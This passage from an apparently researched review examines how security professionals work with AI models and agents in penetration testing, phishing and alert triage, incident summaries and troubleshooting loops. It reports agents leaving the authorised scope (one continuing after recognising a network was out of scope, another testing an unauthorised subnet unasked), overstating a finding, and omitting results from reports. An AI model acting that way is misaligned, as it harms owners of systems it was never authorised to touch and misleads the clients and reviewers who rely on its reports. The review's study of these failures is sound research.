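The highest individual score came from a tester working without a model. The unaided group also made 16 findings that no aided tester made, including ten rated high and one rated critical. Of the 13 aided testers who reached the internal networks, 12 got in through the same web application. Two unaided testers got in through the network's gateway instead, a route that no aided tester used successfully. A client who hires several testers with the same agent may therefore get rather similar tests.

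The agent alone scored higher than the average tester in either group, but it never got beyond the outer zone, where it kept working on one web application and found many valid weaknesses. Human direction seems to explain why the 13 aided testers got further, although a single run is weak evidence of what the agent can do alone. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. One agent system working alone outscored nine of ten professionals on a scoring scheme that rewarded technically difficult findings.

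Two testers in the experiment by Yu and colleagues show how much can depend on one decision about a model's advice. When the agent reported to participant A12 that it had run out of promising attacks, A12 told it to keep looking and to search more widely. The agent then found another way in and reached the internal networks. Participant A13 accepted a similar assessment and stopped trying to get further. This was probably a mistake, since 16 of the 40 testers found a way in. A client could not easily notice this kind of over-reliance, because the report would just contain fewer findings.

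### Leaving the scope

Overreach means testing a system outside the authorised scope. Yu and colleagues counted each operation against an unauthorised machine, and each scan of an unauthorised part of the network, as one instance of overreach. Of the 20 testers who had the agent, 15 overreached at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not have it.

The totals of 505 out-of-scope actions by aided testers and 8 by unaided testers make the typical difference look larger than it was. Four aided testers made between 85 and 133 of these actions each, and together accounted for 87% of their group's total. The other 11 aided testers who left the scope made between 1 and 11 each. Without those four and their matched partners, 11 of 16 aided testers still left the scope, compared with 2 of 16 unaided testers. There is therefore much stronger evidence for the difference in how many testers left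 the scope than for the ratio of 505 to 8.

Some of the gap may be due to measurement, because the researchers had screen recordings and agent logs for the aided group but only screen recordings for the unaided group, where they may have missed more out-of-scope actions. An agent also does far more in eight hours than a person typing commands, so out-of-scope actions could be a small share of its total even when there are many of them, though that would not make them less serious for the owners of the affected systems.

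Testers had a suggestion to check in only some of the cases where they went outside the scope. Participant A03's agent offered several next steps, including testing a network outside the scope, and A03 chose that one. The agent treated the choice as authorisation and began testing. It later recognised that the original scope did not include the network, but it continued, relying on A03's earlier approval.

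It is unclear whether A03 noticed the problem. A menu of next steps can easily make every option seem allowed, and a tester comparing the options may think only about which is most likely to work. Looking up the network in the written scope would have taken seconds, so this was about as clear a case for checking as the decision rule can produce. A03 may have meant only to pick an option from the list, but the agent treated the choice as a change to the rules of the test.

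Participant A14 asked the agent to test the connection to two authorised parts of the network. The agent found a third part, outside the authorised scope, and tested that too without asking. A14 had no chance to judge this test as a suggestion before it ran, so only closer supervision or a technical block on the connection could have stopped it.

Explicit instructions about scope helped only sometimes. When A13's agent proposed targets outside the scope, A13 ruled them out and the agent did not test them. In A12's session, the agent refused to test networks outside the scope, but out-of-scope actions occurred later in the session. Sixteen of the 20 aided testers had fewer out-of-scope actions than the 73 recorded when the agent ran alone, so human involvement may usually reduce them. It is hard to be confident because the agent ran alone only once.

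None of the agents that Lin and colleagues tested left its scope. A member of the research team watched each agent throughout and could stop it, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. A tester who is trying to direct an agent and find weaknesses at the same time is in a very different position. The systems were also real, whereas the testers in the other experiment presumably knew they were working on a practice network, where leaving the scope would harm nobody. But the two experiments also used different models, targets and boundaries, so comparing them doesn't prove that constant watching kept the agents in scope.

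### What reached the reviewers

More findings mean more work for whoever has to confirm them. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, experts assessed 411 candidate findings from the aided group and 139 from the unaided group. They excluded 25.5% of the aided group's candidates, or about 105, and about 27 of the unaided group's. For each finding they accepted, they had to read about 1.34 candidates from aided testers and 1.24 from unaided ones. The agent therefore made the average candidate only slightly less reliable, but it roughly tripled the number to review. A client who gets nearly three times as many valid findings may consider the extra review worthwhile, provided someone has time to do it.

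The exclusion rates don't measure how often the model was wrong, because some excluded results were true but not separate weaknesses, and the testers wrote or approved the reports themselves. All 20 aided testers used the agent to prepare their reports, so any error left in a report had got past both the agent and a person.

Some of the errors would have been easy to catch. Participant A01 submitted a report that named the wrong machine as the source of some stolen passwords. Comparing the address in the report with the correct one in the log would have revealed the mistake. A client who relied on the report could have spent time securing a machine that had not leaked the passwords.

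Participant A02's agent described a suspected password-reset weakness as an account takeover. Participant A04 reported the same weakness but told the agent to state that nobody had completed the attack, and the final report did so. Both testers had the same agent and the same eight hours, but only A04 used their own judgement to check the wording against what the test had shown.

Reports could also omit results. When A10 reminded the agent to look for results from earlier in the session, it found several that were missing from its reports. A19 asked for a similar review and also recovered missing results. Having the same model correct its own omissions would normally make the check only partly independent, but in both cases the agent went back to records from earlier in the test, which were more reliable than its draft.

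Reviewers found it harder to check the findings. The 20 aided testers' sessions left 2,250 files, and the evidence for one finding was often spread over several of them. To confirm one, a reviewer might first have to reconstruct which commands the agent had run, in what order, and what they returned. Yu and colleagues recommend that tools link each finding to the actions and output that support it, which would make checking quicker for both testers and reviewers.

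Lin and colleagues found a larger gap between people and agents. Eight of their ten professionals submitted only valid findings, while the share of valid findings ranged from 55% to 82% across the agents, which had no tester reviewing their claims before submission. Comparing these agents with the aided testers does not establish that adding a tester removes most of the errors. The two studies used different rules for what counts as a valid finding, and 74.5% of the aided testers' candidate findings passed review, which is within the range for agents working alone.

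## Experiments in phishing detection and alert triage

An analyst who decides whether an email or an alert is an attack gives a yes-or-no answer. Researchers who know the correct answer can therefore count mistakes directly, whereas somebody has to grade the reports that penetration testers and reverse engineers produce. Researchers can also plant wrong advice and count how many people follow it.

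### Non-experts with a chat model

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, gave a chat model to two groups of non-experts. In the first group, 34 people looked for phishing emails, fake messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Each person judged three emails alone and three with help from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. In the second group, 24 people who knew some computer science but had never worked as analysts looked for break-ins in records of network traffic. They judged two records alone and two with GPT-4.

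| Task | Attacks missed, alone | Attacks missed, with model | False alarms among items flagged, alone | False alarms among items flagged, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 8.8% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 23.4% |
| Network break-ins | 41.5% | 25.0% | 27.3% | 21.7% |

Both kinds of error became less common in both tasks, and missed break-ins fell the most. GPT-4 alone missed half of the break-ins, so people and the model together missed fewer than either did separately.

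These percentages rest on few judgements. The unaided phishing rates are arithmetically possible only if people judged at least 137 emails alone, but 34 people judging three emails each would give only 102 judgements. Everyone in the network group worked alone first, so practice may explain part of their improvement.

The paper also counts how often people changed their minds. In 14 cases in each task, they replaced a wrong answer with the model's right one. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in eight phishing cases and six network cases, and gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one in three and five. Relative AI reliance, the share of wrong answers that people corrected when the model was right, was therefore 64% for phishing and 70% for network traffic. The paper doesn't report how often people kept a right answer against wrong advice, so relative self-reliance can't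 be calculated from these counts.

About 13% of GPT-4's answers on network traffic were wrong, or roughly six if each of the 48 aided judgements counts once. If that estimate is right, the five harmful changes mean that most of the wrong answers misled somebody who had started out right.

In the phishing task, Tariq and colleagues randomly assigned people to judge the first three of six emails either with the model or alone, then switched the two groups. Those who started with the model kept improving when they later worked alone, which Tariq and colleagues take as a sign that the model had taught them something. But people who started alone improved too, and nobody judged all six emails alone, so the gain could be ordinary practice. On the last three emails, people who had the model also did better than those who no longer had it. Three emails in the same half-hour session are also a weak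 test of lasting skill.

### Professional analysts and planted mistakes

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product with 167 professional security analysts. The agent reads emails that employees have reported as suspicious, gives a verdict on each, and briefly explains it. Bono works for Microsoft, which had a stake in the result, but the trial included cases in which the agent was wrong, and the paper reports what happened in them.

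The agent had judged all 93 emails in Bono's collection correctly, so Bono created mistakes to study by reversing some of the verdicts and attaching plausible explanations taken from similar emails. Each analyst worked through a queue of 25 emails, five of them attacks. In every queue, the two wrong verdicts marked one attack as harmless and one harmless email as malicious.

The 52 analysts in the control group worked without the agent and got their emails in random order. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and the emails it had flagged came first in their queue. Another 59 got the emails in the same order but saw no verdicts. Bono told the analysts who saw verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" ones were correct. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and spotting an attack earned four times as many points as clearing a harmless email.

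The paper's headline results are that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute and scored 77% higher on a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms. Bono calculated both figures for a procedure in which the agent closes every email it considers harmless and analysts see only the rest, so neither describes how analysts did on the whole queue. Both also assume that the agent makes no mistakes, which was true on the original 93 emails. With the planted error rate and more attacks in the queue, the gain in attacks found per minute falls to 3.1 times. In both calculations, about 83% of that gain came from giving analysts fewer harmless emails to read.

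The planted mistakes show much more about reliance. When the agent called an attack harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack (about 26 of 56), compared with 17% of the control group (about 9 of 52). Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The control group missed 18% of the other attacks, so the planted cases weren't unusually hard. Analysts could open screenshots, link lists and the text of each email, and most people without the agent found the attack that way. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the analysts' own check would usually have exposed the error.

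False alarms had no such effect. When the agent called a harmless email malicious, 54% of analysts agreed, but so did 48% of the control group without seeing the agent's verdict, a difference well within chance. Analysts apparently investigated the agent's alarms but more often accepted its all-clears without checking. The language models in *Trusting the Tool* had the same weakness when they audited code.

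Some of the extra misses may have come from the order of the emails. Analysts with the agent always saw the wrongly cleared attack after the flagged emails, when they may have been tired or no longer expecting attacks. Data from the group that had the same order but no verdicts could have helped separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but the paper's table of misses compares only the analysts who saw verdicts with the control group.

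### Splitting the results by whether the advice was right

Bono's published rates are enough to calculate analysts' accuracy over a whole queue and to separate the emails the agent got right from those it got wrong.

| Agent's verdict | Emails per queue | Analysts correct without the agent | Analysts correct with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 23 | 68.0% | 86.3% |
| Wrong | 2 | 67.5% | 50.0% |
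| All emails | 25 | 67.9% | 83.4% |

The agent raised average accuracy by more than 15 percentage points (bottom row), but lowered it by 17.5 points on emails where its verdict was wrong. Those emails barely affected the average because they made up only 2 of the 25. If the rates in the first two rows stayed the same, the agent would raise average accuracy as long as fewer than about half of its verdicts were wrong.

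Even the split table gives every mistake the same weight. Analysts raised an average of 3.2 false alarms per queue with the agent and 7.1 without it, and missed an average of 0.94 of the five attacks with it and 0.89 without it. The whole improvement in accuracy therefore came from fewer false alarms, which saves a SOC a lot of work but doesn't stop more attacks.

*ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade article about AI investigators in SOCs, reports that analysts shown a model's "safe" verdict missed three times as many attacks as unaided analysts. The figure probably comes from Bono's trial, where the ratio was 2.7. That ratio covers only attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. Over the whole queue, the two groups missed about the same number of attacks.

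Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it clears, because analysts mostly agree with it and so gain little from reviewing them. But analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54% of the attacks, and automatic closure would catch none. Analysts spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email. The paper labels the times as seconds, which must be a slip, since nobody could open the files that quickly. Reviewing the 20 cleared emails would therefore take about 36 minutes and catch an average of 0.54 attacks, or one attack every 67 minutes.

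By the decision rule, checking cleared emails is worthwhile if a missed phishing email takes more than 67 minutes to put right. If only one cleared email in 200 were an attack, instead of one in 20, finding each attack would take about 11 hours, and automatic closure would look much more reasonable. The choice therefore depends heavily on the agent's accuracy on cleared emails, and 93 emails are too few to establish it.

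Analysts in the trial with less than a year in the job also caught 8 to 9 percentage points more attacks than their more experienced colleagues, perhaps because junior staff spend more of their time on reported emails. This doesn't show whether junior analysts are better at resisting a wrong verdict. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC practitioners' views, proposes an experiment that could show this, in which junior and senior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model.

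### The Dropzone study

*Beyond the Hype* (2025), from the not-for-profit Cloud Security Alliance, reports an experiment with Dropzone AI, a commercial tool that investigates alerts. The Alliance randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of security operations centre work to use either Dropzone or ordinary investigation tools. Everyone handled two alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and one about a series of failed logins.

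Dropzone stood to benefit from a good result. In its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) describes the company as a corporate member that supported the project but had no influence on its content. Dropzone AI's own *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* states that the company commissioned the study.

People with Dropzone took 58 minutes on the first alert, compared with 105 for people without it, and 30 minutes on the second, compared with 78. The completeness of their investigations also fell less from the first alert to the second, by 16% compared with 29% for people without the tool.

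The size of the accuracy gain is unclear because the sources give different figures. Dropzone AI reports a rise from 68% to 97% on the first alert and from 63% to 85% on the second. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the same scores for people with the tool, but 86% and 81% for people without it, which makes the gains 11 and 4 percentage points instead of 29 and 22. The press release gives gains of 22% on the first alert and 29% on the second.

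None of these accounts mentions a case in which Dropzone was wrong. According to the passage Virtualization Review quotes, the study concentrated on alerts "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". On such an alert, an analyst who simply agrees with a correct tool gets the same right answer as one who checks everything. The experiment is reasonable evidence that Dropzone speeds up an investigation when it is right, but it can't show what analysts do when the tool is wrong.

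The article also treats the two groups' similar confidence, between 3.6 and 3.7 on a four-point scale, as evidence against over-reliance. This doesn't follow, because an analyst can accept a bad verdict without feeling more confident than usual.

### When a search finds nothing

Experiments with planted errors test how people respond to a wrong all-clear, but not how a model comes to give one. A model can do so by misreading an empty search. Suppose an alert reports a strange program on a company laptop, and a model with access to the logs searches for network connections from that laptop in the previous hour and finds none. This is useful evidence if the laptop made no connections, but the search would also come back empty if the model had used the wrong address or hour, or if the laptop had stopped sending its logs. The model's report that it found no sign of an attack would be accurate,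 but closing the alert on that basis could be a mistake.

Antipov describes how easily a search can miss events in a poorly kept network. One server's clock runs slow, another records local time without a time zone, and a third stopped sending logs long ago. An analyst can test a search by first using it to look for something that is certainly there, such as the event that set off the alert. If the search can't find that, an empty result isn't evidence that nothing happened.

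Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured how often models make this mistake, without involving human participants. They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a multi-stage attack, and took 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, had to search the logs and then dismiss each alert or pass it to an analyst. They tested it with five sets of instructions, ranging from a single quick pass to repeated searching and self-review.

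The model dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts under every set of instructions. When told to search step by step, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts if its searches found no records and 30.3% if at least one search found records. In the single quick pass, it dismissed 80.0% and 27.6%, respectively. For harmless alerts, the dismissal rate differed by at most 2.8 percentage points depending on whether a search found anything.

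Empty searches provided almost no evidence here about whether an alert was an attack. Of the 1,148 investigations that found no records and ended in dismissal, 211 (18.4%) concerned attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of all the alerts, so these dismissals were about as reliable as closing alerts at random. Dismissing an alert after an empty search still looks sensible because the other 937 dismissals were correct. This habit explains only some of the 602 missed attacks, since in 391 of them the model had found some records and dismissed the alert anyway.

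Asking the model to review its own decisions made them less accurate overall. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, while another corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. In the first, the model made most of its changes without any new records, so it was mainly reinterpreting what it already had. An analyst who asks a model whether it is sure about dismissing an alert may therefore get a different answer that is no more accurate.

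Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which is allowed to close an alert only after finding positive evidence that it is harmless or searching thoroughly enough to justify closing it. A separate agent challenges each proposed decision, and another makes the final decision. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, only slightly more than the share that were attacks.

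That result may not hold in a real SOC. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the test and none of the harmless ones, so a filter that passed on everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attacks with no false alarms. The test is therefore a poor guide to how well AIDA would handle more varied alerts. The mistake about empty searches seems to depend less on this set of alerts, although newer models may make it less often.

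An operator can make the same mistake with a chat model that has no access to the logs. The operator runs the search and pastes in the empty result, and the model's answer treats it as a sign that nothing is wrong. But the operator chose the search terms and may notice that they were wrong. When an agent runs the search, an operator who sees only "no related activity found" has to open the agent's record to learn what it searched for.

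### Summarising an incident

After an investigation, an analyst writes a short summary for managers, auditors and lawyers. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, studied whether a model could write these summaries for 50 real incidents at Google. Most of the researchers and all 18 analysts worked for Google, and the model was Google's own Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the company had a stake in this study too. Nobody planted errors, but the model made many.

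Fifteen analysts compared the model's summaries with those colleagues had written at the time, without labels showing which was which. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They found important details missing from the model's summary in 35% of cases and factual errors in 42%. One summary implied that an attack had been stopped before any malware ran, although the first stage had run. Another falsely reported that the team was working with the manufacturer.

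Analysts criticised the accuracy of the human summaries in only 4% of cases, but in 41% they praised the model's completeness, often because it included details that the human author had left out. One analyst mistook a human summary for the model's and complained about its "many hallucinations".

Analysts edited 75 of the model's drafts, and two colleagues who had not previously taken part compared these joint summaries with the original human ones. They preferred the joint version in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and the original in 17 (11%). The model's unedited summaries won only 39% of comparisons with the same originals, though the study didn't compare joint and unedited summaries directly.

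The model may not account for all of that advantage. The original authors wrote their summaries during a normal working day, while the editors knew that researchers would study theirs. A fairer comparison would have used the 67 summaries that the same analysts wrote from scratch during the experiment. The judges also gave only an overall preference, which doesn't show how many errors remained in the joint versions.

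The analysts seem to have checked the drafts. They reported correcting at least a few factual errors in 44 of the 75 (59%), whereas analysts comparing finished summaries had found errors in 42%. But they changed less than 1% of the text in about a quarter of the drafts. Some of these drafts were probably good, but others may have contained errors that the analysts missed.

Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of that time probably went into reading up on an incident from 2022 or 2023. An analyst who had just finished the investigation would already know what had happened and should be quicker to notice errors in a draft.

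## How troubleshooting loops form: evidence from session logs

An analyst judging a reported email gets one verdict from the model and accepts or rejects it. But most hands-on work takes many exchanges, and each answer depends on what the operator pasted in after the previous one, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. Session logs, which record both sides of a conversation, are the best evidence of how this happens.

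### What competitors planned and what they did

The most detailed logs come from the 24-hour contest that Tang and colleagues ran. They contain 2,299 messages in 168 chats, from 38 of the 41 competitors who had the assistant. The median chat had 9 messages and the longest had 56. One researcher labelled what happened in each chat, such as a competitor handing over a whole challenge, and relabelled 50 of the chats three weeks later with broadly similar results. A second researcher might have labelled them differently.

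In a survey before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the model by trial and error, 63% to ask it to confirm their own ideas, 61% to refine solutions with it, and 41% to reject some of its suggestions. In the logs, delegation was the most common way of working, with a prevalence of 38%. Typically, a competitor pasted in the full text of a challenge and added something like "solve this". Confirming, refining and rejecting averaged only 16%.

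The survey and log percentages are not directly comparable, because the survey counted people who expected to use a way of working at all, while the log figures are shares of a typical participant's messages or tasks. Someone who planned to reject bad suggestions, and did so twice in 24 hours, kept to the plan but barely affects the log figure. The change in how the ways of working rank is better evidence. The researcher counted 398 cases of delegation, 210 of them involving whole challenges, and only 120 cases of trial and error.

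Teams also changed how they delegated as the contest went on. Lower-scoring teams began handing over larger and vaguer tasks. A competitor who had first asked which command would produce a particular output might later ask only "What should I try next?" Higher-scoring teams often handed over whole challenges at the start, perhaps to collect the easy points, and later broke the harder ones into smaller tasks. Delegating a whole challenge was therefore not a sign of a weak team, and what people did when the model's first answer failed mattered more.

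### How quickly they ran commands

In the logs, a median of 23 seconds passed between the model suggesting a command or some code and the competitor pasting in the output. In that time the competitor had to copy the command, run it and copy the result, which left enough time to read a short command but not to look up its options or follow a page of code. This departs from competitors' stated preference for understanding a command before running it.

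Competitors rarely rejected commands or code openly after reviewing them. Tang and colleagues report that this happened in under 1% of cases, but they don't give the number of cases. Their list of labels has 23 rejections and 520 suggested commands or pieces of code, which would make the rate 4.4%. The lower figure may be a median across participants, many of whom probably rejected nothing.

A log contains only what people typed into the chat. A competitor who rejects a command and tries something else may leave no record of the rejection, and the chat doesn't record a check in the manual or a question to a teammate. The 23-second median covers only commands whose output came back, so it leaves out any that people considered and dropped. It also doesn't show what competitors were thinking while a command ran.

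The stakes were also low, so running a command to see what happened often made sense under the rule for single suggestions. The same people might work more slowly on a client's server. The logs are good evidence that people run commands quickly in a contest, but much weaker evidence that they were wrong to do so.

The speed with which competitors accepted a direction is harder to defend. When the model proposed a next step that nobody had asked for, they approved it or carried it out after a median of 14 seconds. Approving a direction can commit an operator to an hour of work, and running its first command may not show whether the direction is right.

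### How a loop takes hold

The challenge author, who read six of the chats closely for Tang and colleagues, saw competitors fall into "rabbit holes", where they kept working on a solution that could not succeed. In an invented example of how this can happen, a practice machine can't open files on a file server because the server moved to a new address last week and the machine still has the old one.

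The operator writes, "Can't connect to the file server, how do I fix it?" The prompt doesn't mention the move, which the operator may have forgotten or may not think relevant. Prompts with so little context were common in the contest. The researcher who labelled the chats rated 38% of prompts as low quality, meaning they gave the model little or no information, context or constraints. The researcher rated only 23% as high quality.

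The model suggests that a firewall is blocking the connection and supplies a command to change the firewall's settings. The guess is reasonable because firewalls often cause such problems and nothing in the prompt counts against it. The operator runs the command, but the connection still fails, and the operator pastes the error message into the chat without reading it.

Competitors pasted in output with little or no comment 407 times. The challenge author thought some of them were little more than an interface between the model and the machine. In the example, the error message includes the address the machine tried to reach. The model has no way to detect that this address is out of date, but the operator would probably notice. By not reading the message, the operator misses the best chance to correct the diagnosis.

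The model then proposes another firewall setting. In the contest, it offered next steps unprompted 949 times, and competitors gave a simple approval 340 times. The challenge author considered these ready-made next steps critical to the loop. They are convenient, but with them the operator never has to ask whether the firewall is the problem.

After five or six fixes, the operator has spent an hour on the firewall and changed several settings, some of which may now be causing new problems. Starting again would mean accepting that the hour was wasted, and the next fix might work. The chats can't show whether competitors reasoned like this, but the challenge author saw competitors' requests get worse when they ran out of ideas. They asked for the same explanation again or told the model to "give the flag", and the model's suggestions became less useful in turn.

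Some competitors avoided troubleshooting loops by adding observations of their own. One high-scoring team told the model that "there appears to be intentional delay in server ping response", a clue it could use. People who reported more experience with AI succeeded in 62% of tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27% for people who reported little. However, the researcher couldn't determine the outcome of about a third of the tasks, and the more experienced people may also have chosen more suitable tasks.

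The account of rabbit holes depends heavily on one reader who knew every solution, so a direction that seemed reasonable at the time would have looked obviously wrong to that reader. The six chats also came from intermediate and high-scoring teams, although the paper uses them to explain how people with little expertise got stuck. Each step in the loop was common, but the counts don't measure how often the steps occurred together or how long people stayed stuck.

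One person's records give some idea of how long a loop can last. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes how one of its authors, a computer science student with about six years' experience running IT systems but none with security contests, tried five contest challenges with an agent. The student solved four but failed to solve the fifth, a cryptography puzzle, in 20 attempts over ten hours. The four survey respondents who reported on the same puzzle averaged 2.25 attempts and 3.25 hours.

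The student made more attempts than the survey average on all five challenges and spent less time on each attempt. Schachner and Wachter see this as rapid exploration of strategies, which could help a beginner learn. It could equally mean that the agent made it easy for the student to try again before understanding why the last attempt had failed. The student also reported relying more on the agent after repeated obstacles. Repeated failure would normally be a reason to rely on it less, unless the student had no other way to continue.

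### Asking again for the whole answer

When an answer failed, some competitors in the contest asked for the whole solution again, which Tang and colleagues call "answer shopping". Among the lowest-scoring teams and those with the least knowledge of the field, 23% of requests to solve a whole challenge led to another request to solve the same one.

The competitors repeated the request in the same chat and added no information. The model produced each new answer with the failed ones still in the chat, so the answers were not independent. Asking more than once can be sensible, and the researchers gave each autonomous agent up to three attempts at a challenge. Because a model's answers vary, collecting several independent answers and taking the most common one can improve reliability.

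It is unclear how well answer shopping worked. The main text of the February 2026 paper, which Tang and colleagues later published as *From Assistance to Autonomy*, gives answer shopping a success rate of 13%, compared with 27% for novices overall. But the appendix defines that 13% as the share of repeated requests that ended in failure. If the appendix is right, the figure doesn't show that answer shopping did worse than other methods. It also doesn't mean the other 87% succeeded, because many tasks had no known outcome.

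Tang and colleagues compare answer shopping to playing a slot machine, where occasional wins keep people going, and they infer this partly from the low success rate. Without that figure, there is a simpler explanation. Asking again takes a few seconds and the scoring system shows at once whether a flag is right, so people may have kept asking because it took little effort rather than because they felt compelled to.

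Answer shopping would be much riskier in a penetration test. A penetration test has no scoring system to reject false findings, so a tester who keeps asking the model will eventually get an answer that looks convincing, and may stop there.

### Models that repeat their own mistakes

An operator who pastes output without thinking can keep a loop going, but a model can also get stuck on its own. Tang and colleagues found that most failures by the agents they studied involved unproductive retries or limits in the agents' tools. On a programming puzzle, Claude Code misunderstood the task, wrote a solution that failed, and then kept rewriting the same logic in different ways until it ran out of time. Agents using a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, often reread the challenge and started again, discarding what they had already learned.

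In another case, an agent had to find a password in a program with a graphical window, but its test machine had no display. The agent used its whole budget trying to make the program run. A person with reverse-engineering experience then stepped in three times. They told the agent to study the code without running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to inspect more of the code. With that help, the agent solved the challenge.

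The agent's developers used this approach on all five challenges it had failed and solved two of them, which raised its score from 4,900 to 5,700. They already knew where the agent had failed, whereas an operator in the middle of a loop does not. But the password example shows how an operator can help even when the model does nearly all the work. The person noticed that the agent was trying to solve the wrong problem, which an operator who only forwards output can't do.

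Long conversations may make early mistakes harder to correct. A chat model normally generates each answer from the conversation so far, including any wrong diagnosis it made and the failed attempts to act on it. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the software has to drop or summarise parts of it, which can remove important details. One tester in the survey by Yu and colleagues worried about this after finding that limits on an agent's actions could disappear when the software compressed the conversation. The tester also found that the agent might not follow these limits consistently even when they remained.

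People who build agents expect them to get stuck. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that 18 teams of beginners had built for a class contest. All 18 teams included safeguards against failure, typically strict formats for actions, rules for retrying and ways to detect loops. Seven also managed the agent's memory, for example by having it write regular summaries. In an ordinary chat, the operator usually has to notice the repetition and decide what the model still needs to know.

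It is hard to tell from session logs how much a long conversation itself harms a model's answers. In Tang and colleagues' contest, some competitors put several challenges into one very long chat, despite instructions not to. These competitors all had little or no experience with AI and tended to write poor prompts. Difficult problems also lead to longer chats. A higher failure rate in long chats could therefore come from the length, the prompts or the difficulty of the problems.

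A long dialogue isn't a reliable sign that somebody is stuck. Xi and colleagues also used the language model GPT-5.2 to label 48 dialogues from a more advanced contest. Dialogues in which the chat model led the work averaged 1.79 rounds, while those in which people shared the reasoning averaged 10.29. The longer dialogues contained more checking and more attempts to break the problem into parts.

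GPT-5.2 labelled 26 of the 48 dialogues as showing "blind iteration" and 19 as showing validation. Two people reviewed 15 of the dialogues and agreed with its labels on 12, so these numbers are approximate. Blind iteration was especially common where the model led, even though an average of 1.79 rounds leaves little room for repetition. This may be because some teams used coding tools that can take many actions in a single round.

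### When to leave a loop

An operator needs a way to tell a difficult but correct path from a wrong one. Each failed fix is evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much it should count.

Suppose the operator with the unreachable file server is 70% sure at first that the firewall is to blame. If it is, each firewall fix still has a 50% chance of failing, because the setting may be wrong. If it isn't, each fix has a 90% chance of failing, and works the other 10% of the time by luck, perhaps because it restarts the network connection. After n failures, belief in the firewall should be:

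0.7 × 0.5ⁿ ÷ (0.7 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.9ⁿ)

After three failures, this is 0.0875 ÷ (0.0875 + 0.2187), or about 29%. The last column of the table assumes three other possible causes, all equally likely.

| Failed fixes | Belief in the firewall | Chance the next firewall fix works | Belief in each of three other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 38% | 10% |
| 1 | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| 2 | 42% | 27% | 19% |
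| 3 | 29% | 21% | 24% |
| 4 | 18% | 17% | 27% |

When the operator should stop working on the firewall depends on how many other causes are possible. If there is only one, it becomes more likely than the firewall after the second failure, at 58% to 42%. If there are three, the firewall is still the most likely single cause after three failures, although its probability is below 50%, and the operator should switch after the fourth. This assumes that a fix takes equally long for every cause. The hour already spent does not affect the decision, because the operator cannot recover it either way.

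The calculation also assumes that each fix is a new attempt. A reworded version of a failed fix will almost certainly fail again whether or not the firewall is to blame, so the operator makes no progress and learns nothing about the cause. Claude Code's repeated solutions to the programming puzzle had this fault. Twenty failures can therefore be much weaker evidence than they seem, and an operator who wants to test a path properly should ask for a fix that differs from the earlier ones.

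Testing the diagnosis directly is usually better than trying another fix. Suppose a two-minute test for a blocked connection comes back positive 95% of the time when the firewall is to blame, and 10% of the time when it isn't. If the test comes back negative, the probability that the firewall is to blame falls from 70% to about 11%. This result is stronger evidence than four failed fixes and takes less time to get. An operator in a loop may never think of such a test, because the model keeps suggesting fixes.

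Real operators don't know these percentages, but experienced ones have some idea of how often a correct approach should fail or how long it should take. In the penetration-testing experiment by Yu and colleagues, participant A19 noticed that an attack was taking longer than it should and asked the agent to investigate. The agent found the problem, changed its approach and eventually took full control of the machine. A beginner might have assumed the delay was normal, and that kind of mistake makes it much harder to learn from a failure.

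### How testers redirected an agent

Yu and colleagues also recorded how the 20 testers who had an agent intervened during their eight-hour tests. Two experts labelled 1,131 interventions by what the tester was trying to do, and compared the agent's direction before and after each one. An intervention could have more than one label, so the percentages in the table add up to more than 100%.

| What the tester did | Interventions | Share of all | Agent's path changed |
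|---|---|---|---|
| Steered the next step | 544 | 48.1% | 44.7% |
| Restricted or stopped the work | 243 | 21.5% | 45.7% |
| Gave information | 196 | 17.3% | 26.0% |
| Approved a proposal | 193 | 17.1% | 16.1% |
| Asked for information or a check | 146 | 12.9% | 18.5% |
| Corrected an error | 40 | 3.5% | 20.0% |

Overall, the agent switched paths after 31.0% of interventions, added a new direction to its existing path after 3.6%, and otherwise continued as before. A tester may have good reason to keep an agent on a promising path, so continuing isn't necessarily a failure of oversight. The figures also don't show whether switching was a good idea.

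Yu and colleagues counted choosing an option from the agent's own list as steering. By that measure, these testers steered the agent about twice as often as they simply approved its proposal, even when it had stopped and was waiting for an answer. This makes them look much more active than the competitors who approved steps after 14 seconds. But a tester who picks the second of three suggestions has made a decision and still may not have thought about whether all three are wrong.

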